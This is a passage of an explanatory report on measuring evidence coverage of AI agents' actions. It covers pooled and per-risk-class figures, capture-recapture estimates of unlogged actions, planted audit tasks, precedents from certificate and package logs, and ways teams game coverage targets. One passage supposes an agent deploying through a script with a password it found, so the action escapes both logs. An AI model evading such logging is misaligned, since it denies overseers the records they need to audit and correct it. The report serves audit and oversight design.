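| Month one | 891 of 900 (99%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 951 of 1,000 (95.1%) |
| Month two | 1,881 of 1,900 (99%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1,921 of 2,000 (96.1%) |

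The pooled figure rose by a point even though coverage of high-risk actions fell by 20 points. With month one's mix of actions, month two's pooled figure would have been 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%. A company that wants a single line on a chart can use fixed weights like these and show the separate figures alongside it.

Two months can also have the same number of misses in the same class but different problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions lack a record each month. If the misses are scattered, the harness may be dropping one kind of tool call. If they are consecutive, the evidence store was probably down for about a day and a half, and a reviewer can't reconstruct anything from that time. Gap burden, the total amount missing, could be the same in both cases, so the report should also give the number of gaps and the length of the longest.

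If each action had an independent 5% chance of going unrecorded, five misses in a row would occur in about one month in 3,400, so such a run is a reason to look for a common cause.

The company could also report coverage in hours, which Hillier's format accepts as units. A 36-hour outage in May would leave 708 of 744 hours covered. The gateway would have to write a short record every hour, even when the agent is idle, because otherwise an idle night would look like an outage.

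### Estimating actions that neither record holds

All these figures leave out actions that are in neither the agent's log nor the second writer's. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method of comparing two catches can be used here. Suppose the gateway's log has 940 governed actions for the month, the agent's log has 900, and 870 are in both:

1. The gateway's log contains 870 of the agent's 900 entries, or 96.7%.
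2. If the gateway logged the same share of all governed actions, its 940 entries are 96.7% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 940 × 900 / 870, or about 972.

The two logs together contain 970 different actions, so by this estimate, about two more are in neither. Multiplying the number of actions found only in one log by the number found only in the other, then dividing by the number found in both, gives the same result: 70 × 30 / 870 = 2.4.

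This assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an action missing from one log is as likely as any other action to be in the second. An agent that deploys through a script with a password it found can break this assumption, because the deployment may be missing from both logs. If 50 such deployments were missing from both, the true total would be about 1,022, but the estimate would still be 972 because none of its three inputs would change. A shared outage also makes the estimate too low, since it hides actions from both logs.

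Poor matching makes it too high. If mismatched identifiers hid ten of the 870 matches, the estimate would rise to 984.

#### A test on website certificates

VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem*, published counts that make it possible to try the method on real data. They compared the public certificate logs with Censys, a search engine that collects certificates by scanning the internet, and looked for further certificates in other ways. They didn't make a two-list estimate themselves, but the formula gives the last column here:

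| Certificates | In both | Only in the logs | Only in Censys | Found in neither | Estimate for neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All that they found | 4,927,174 | 10,447,762 | 1,521,414 | 92,886 | 3.2 million |
| From a scan of .com, .net and .org | 1,283,379 | 1,073,965 | 37,825 | 36,077 | 31,653 |

In the first row, the estimate is about 35 times the number the other searches found. Some of the difference may be certificates that no search could reach, but the two lists are clearly not independent. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, submitted all its certificates to the logs, while Censys lacked 90.8% of them. The logs lacked 29.6% of the certificates from another issuer, GoDaddy. When one list covers well what the other covers poorly, few certificates appear in both, and the estimate is too high.

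The second row covers a more uniform population, and the scan provides a third list to check the estimate against. The estimate is only 12% below the number the scan found. One good result doesn't validate the method, but it suggests making a separate estimate for each kind of action and checking it against a third list where one exists.

VanderSloot and colleagues also found the third list, the scan, useful. The logs and Censys together held 99.4% of all the certificates the researchers found, but the researchers distrusted this figure because most of those certificates came from those two sources. Of the certificates in the scan, the logs and Censys held 98.5%.

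### Random checks and planted actions

A company that can't compare every action can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen actions all have a proper record, the miss rate is probably below about 1%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. A higher rate would produce a sample with no misses less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

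The sample has to come from a list other than the agent's own log, such as the hosting provider's list of deployments. It also has to cover the whole month, because 300 checks from one Tuesday would miss an outage on Friday.

The 1% bound applies only to the population as a whole. If a tenth of the actions are high-risk, about 30 of the 300 checks will cover them, and 30 clean checks only show that the miss rate for high-risk actions is probably below 10%. With 100 high-risk actions a month, it is better to check them all. A small change between samples, such as from three misses in 300 one month to six the next, could easily be chance.

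Planted actions can test routes that no list covers. An auditor gives the agent 50 harmless tasks, such as paying one cent to an account the company owns, and keeps a sealed list of them. If 47 appear in the evidence chain, the recording rate for these tasks is 94%. Some of the tasks should use routes that might bypass the gateway, such as deploying through a script.

The team that runs the agent mustn't be able to recognise the planted tasks, or it could take special care with them. The company should also leave them out of its ordinary coverage figure, because 50 well-recorded one-cent payments would raise that figure. A clean result applies only to the routes the auditor thought of. Even on those routes, the miss rate could still be up to about 6% when all 50 planted tasks are recorded.

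### The precedent of certificate logs

Website certificates are a useful precedent because researchers have measured how many of them leave public evidence. When an issuer submits a certificate to a log, the log returns a signed timestamp that promises to add it, and a browser can require such timestamps before it accepts the certificate. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, used data from Google's Chrome browser and web crawler. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) used traffic at one university. The published shares vary widely:

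| Unit | Share with log evidence | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid certificates that VanderSloot and colleagues found | 90.5% | August–September 2016 |
| Encrypted requests in Chrome | 71.1% | Week to 1 February 2018 |
| Encrypted connections in Chrome | 63.2% | The same week |
| The 10,000 most popular websites, if encrypted | 54.0% | January 2018 |
| 1.9 million websites that Chrome users visited, if encrypted | 36.0% | January 2018 |
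| Encrypted connections at one university | 32.6% | Published in 2018 |

The rows count different things, so the drop from the first to the last does not show that logging collapsed. The first row counts each certificate once, even if nobody visits the website, and more than a quarter of those certificates came from Let's Encrypt, which logged everything. The two Chrome figures for the same week differ by eight points because one connection can carry many requests. A series about agents could jump in the same way if the company switched from counting tool calls to counting tasks.

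Stark and colleagues also had no historical Chrome data on whether connections met the browser's full policy, only on how many valid timestamps they had. They used "at least two valid timestamps" as a substitute, after finding that only 0.1% to 0.2% of encrypted websites had timestamps but failed the policy. A company that restates an old series could also use a substitute measure, provided it publishes a similar check.

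Most of the growth came from browser rules and a few large companies. Google announced in 2013 that Chrome would require logging for one premium type of certificate, but most issuers started only in the month before the January 2015 deadline. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, 42.4% of those that met the policy used certificates from one hosting company, Cloudflare. Website owners mostly didn't have to do anything. This suggests that switching on evidence records by default in a few widely used agent harnesses and gateways would achieve more than asking each company to build its own.

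Chrome requires logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*. In the week to 2 September 2018, the requirement applied to 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those met it. Eight of the ten websites that caused the most errors belonged to governments.

There seems to be no newer published share of this kind, perhaps because enforcement has made the question less interesting. Firefox began requiring logging on desktop in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and later on Android (Mozilla, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*). *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) already called it safe to assume that any certificate a browser accepts is in at least one log. That is an inference from the browsers' rules,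 and it doesn't extend to certificates that only other software uses.

The assumption also depends on logs adding every certificate they timestamp. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes an attack in which a log issues a timestamp but never adds the certificate. The Chrome figures count timestamps, so they wouldn't reveal this. A company should likewise distinguish actions whose records the evidence store confirmed receiving from actions whose records an auditor could later retrieve.

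### The precedent of software packages

Software packages are closer to the release example. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and automated workflow produced a package. Registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, publish these attestations next to the packages. Recent figures come from PyPI's 2025 review of the year, *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026).

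| Population | Share with an attestation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Packages in four registries, by latest version, 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |

A busy project adds to the first row with every upload but counts only once in the second. In each of three samples that Santos-Grueiro collected, just three packages accounted for 60% to 71% of all npm releases, so a share of releases would mostly reflect those three. An agent that makes thousands of tiny payments could dominate a company's series in the same way.

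Packages can also lose coverage. Of 188 packages that had published a stable release with an attestation, 19 later published one without. A count of packages with "at least one attested release" can't show this, because it never falls. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, a public tracker of the 360 most downloaded PyPI packages, uses the latest release instead. It also separates packages whose last upload came before attestations existed from those that could have an attestation and don't. An agent report could similarly distinguish old software that can't write records from software that should have written one.

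Early adopters' results are a poor guide to everyone else's. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt packages from their source code and compared them with the published versions. Packages with attestations did much better, but mainly because their developers already released software more carefully. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the attestations, using it improved the results by at most 3.6 percentage points. If a company's most careful team adopts evidence records first, its results will probably be better than those of later teams.

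An attestation doesn't make a package safe. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own approved workflows.

His main experiment shows that a new definition can change which items are counted while barely changing the total. The installation program pnpm can refuse a package version that has weaker evidence than an earlier one. An older release of pnpm blocked 76 of 997 recently updated packages. A newer release, which ranks the evidence differently, blocked 77 on the same day, but these included seven new packages and left out six of the original 76. A company that restates its coverage should therefore publish which actions changed status as well as the new total.

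### No series for agents yet

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have published a time series of evidence coverage for AI agents. The available figures come from single experiments, such as the audit of sixteen frameworks by Dai and colleagues, so they don't show whether coverage is improving.

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short standard report on how well an agent system can be audited. If companies published one for every version of an agent, the cards would form a series over time. Nian and colleagues also define audit detection latency, the time between a violation and the moment an auditor establishes it. This would be worth tracking alongside coverage, because a company could record 99% of its agents' actions every month and still take longer and longer to detect violations.

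As a simple first series, a company could publish the number of releases in its hosting provider's list each month and the number with a complete evidence record.

### How to meet a target without better records

A manager who has to meet a coverage target may find it easier to change the count than to improve the records. In month two of the earlier example, a team could meet a pooled target of 95% by recording all 1,900 low-risk actions and none of the 100 high-risk ones.

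Separate targets prevent that but encourage reclassification. Suppose the team decides that 50 of the unrecorded high-risk actions were low-risk after all:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Low-risk | 1,881 of 1,900 (99.0%) | 1,881 of 1,950 (96.5%) |
| Together | 1,921 of 2,000 (96.1%) | 1,921 of 2,000 (96.1%) |

High-risk coverage doubles without a single new record, and low-risk coverage is still respectable.

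Splitting a recorded action into smaller ones also raises coverage. Suppose an agent makes ten payments of €9,600 and records five of them, so coverage is 50%. If it splits one of the recorded payments into 96 payments of €100 and records each, it has 100 records for 105 payments, and coverage rises to 95.2%. Combining unrecorded actions raises coverage too, for instance when five unrecorded changes go live as one release.

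Several reporting rules make these tricks harder:

- A written rule assigns the risk class, and nobody may reclassify an action after seeing whether it has a record.
- When the classes change, the report gives the figures under both the old and the new classes, along with the number of actions that moved. An auditor checks a sample of those.
- The report measures effects as well as actions. In the payment example, the share of money with a record is 50% before and after the split.
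- Each figure comes with the kinds of claim it can support, as Hillier requires for populations behind a claim of absence. A series about payments then can't serve as evidence about releases.
- The target includes a limit on the longest gap, so that a good month can't make up for a lost weekend.

Someone other than the team with the target has to apply these rules. The target also shouldn't penalize people for finding missing actions. Suppose a month has 950 records for 1,000 known actions, or 95% coverage. If an engineer then discovers 40 deployments that bypassed the gateway, the number of known actions rises to 1,040 and coverage falls to 91.3%. The company knows more about its agent, but a team whose bonus depends on coverage is worse off for having looked.
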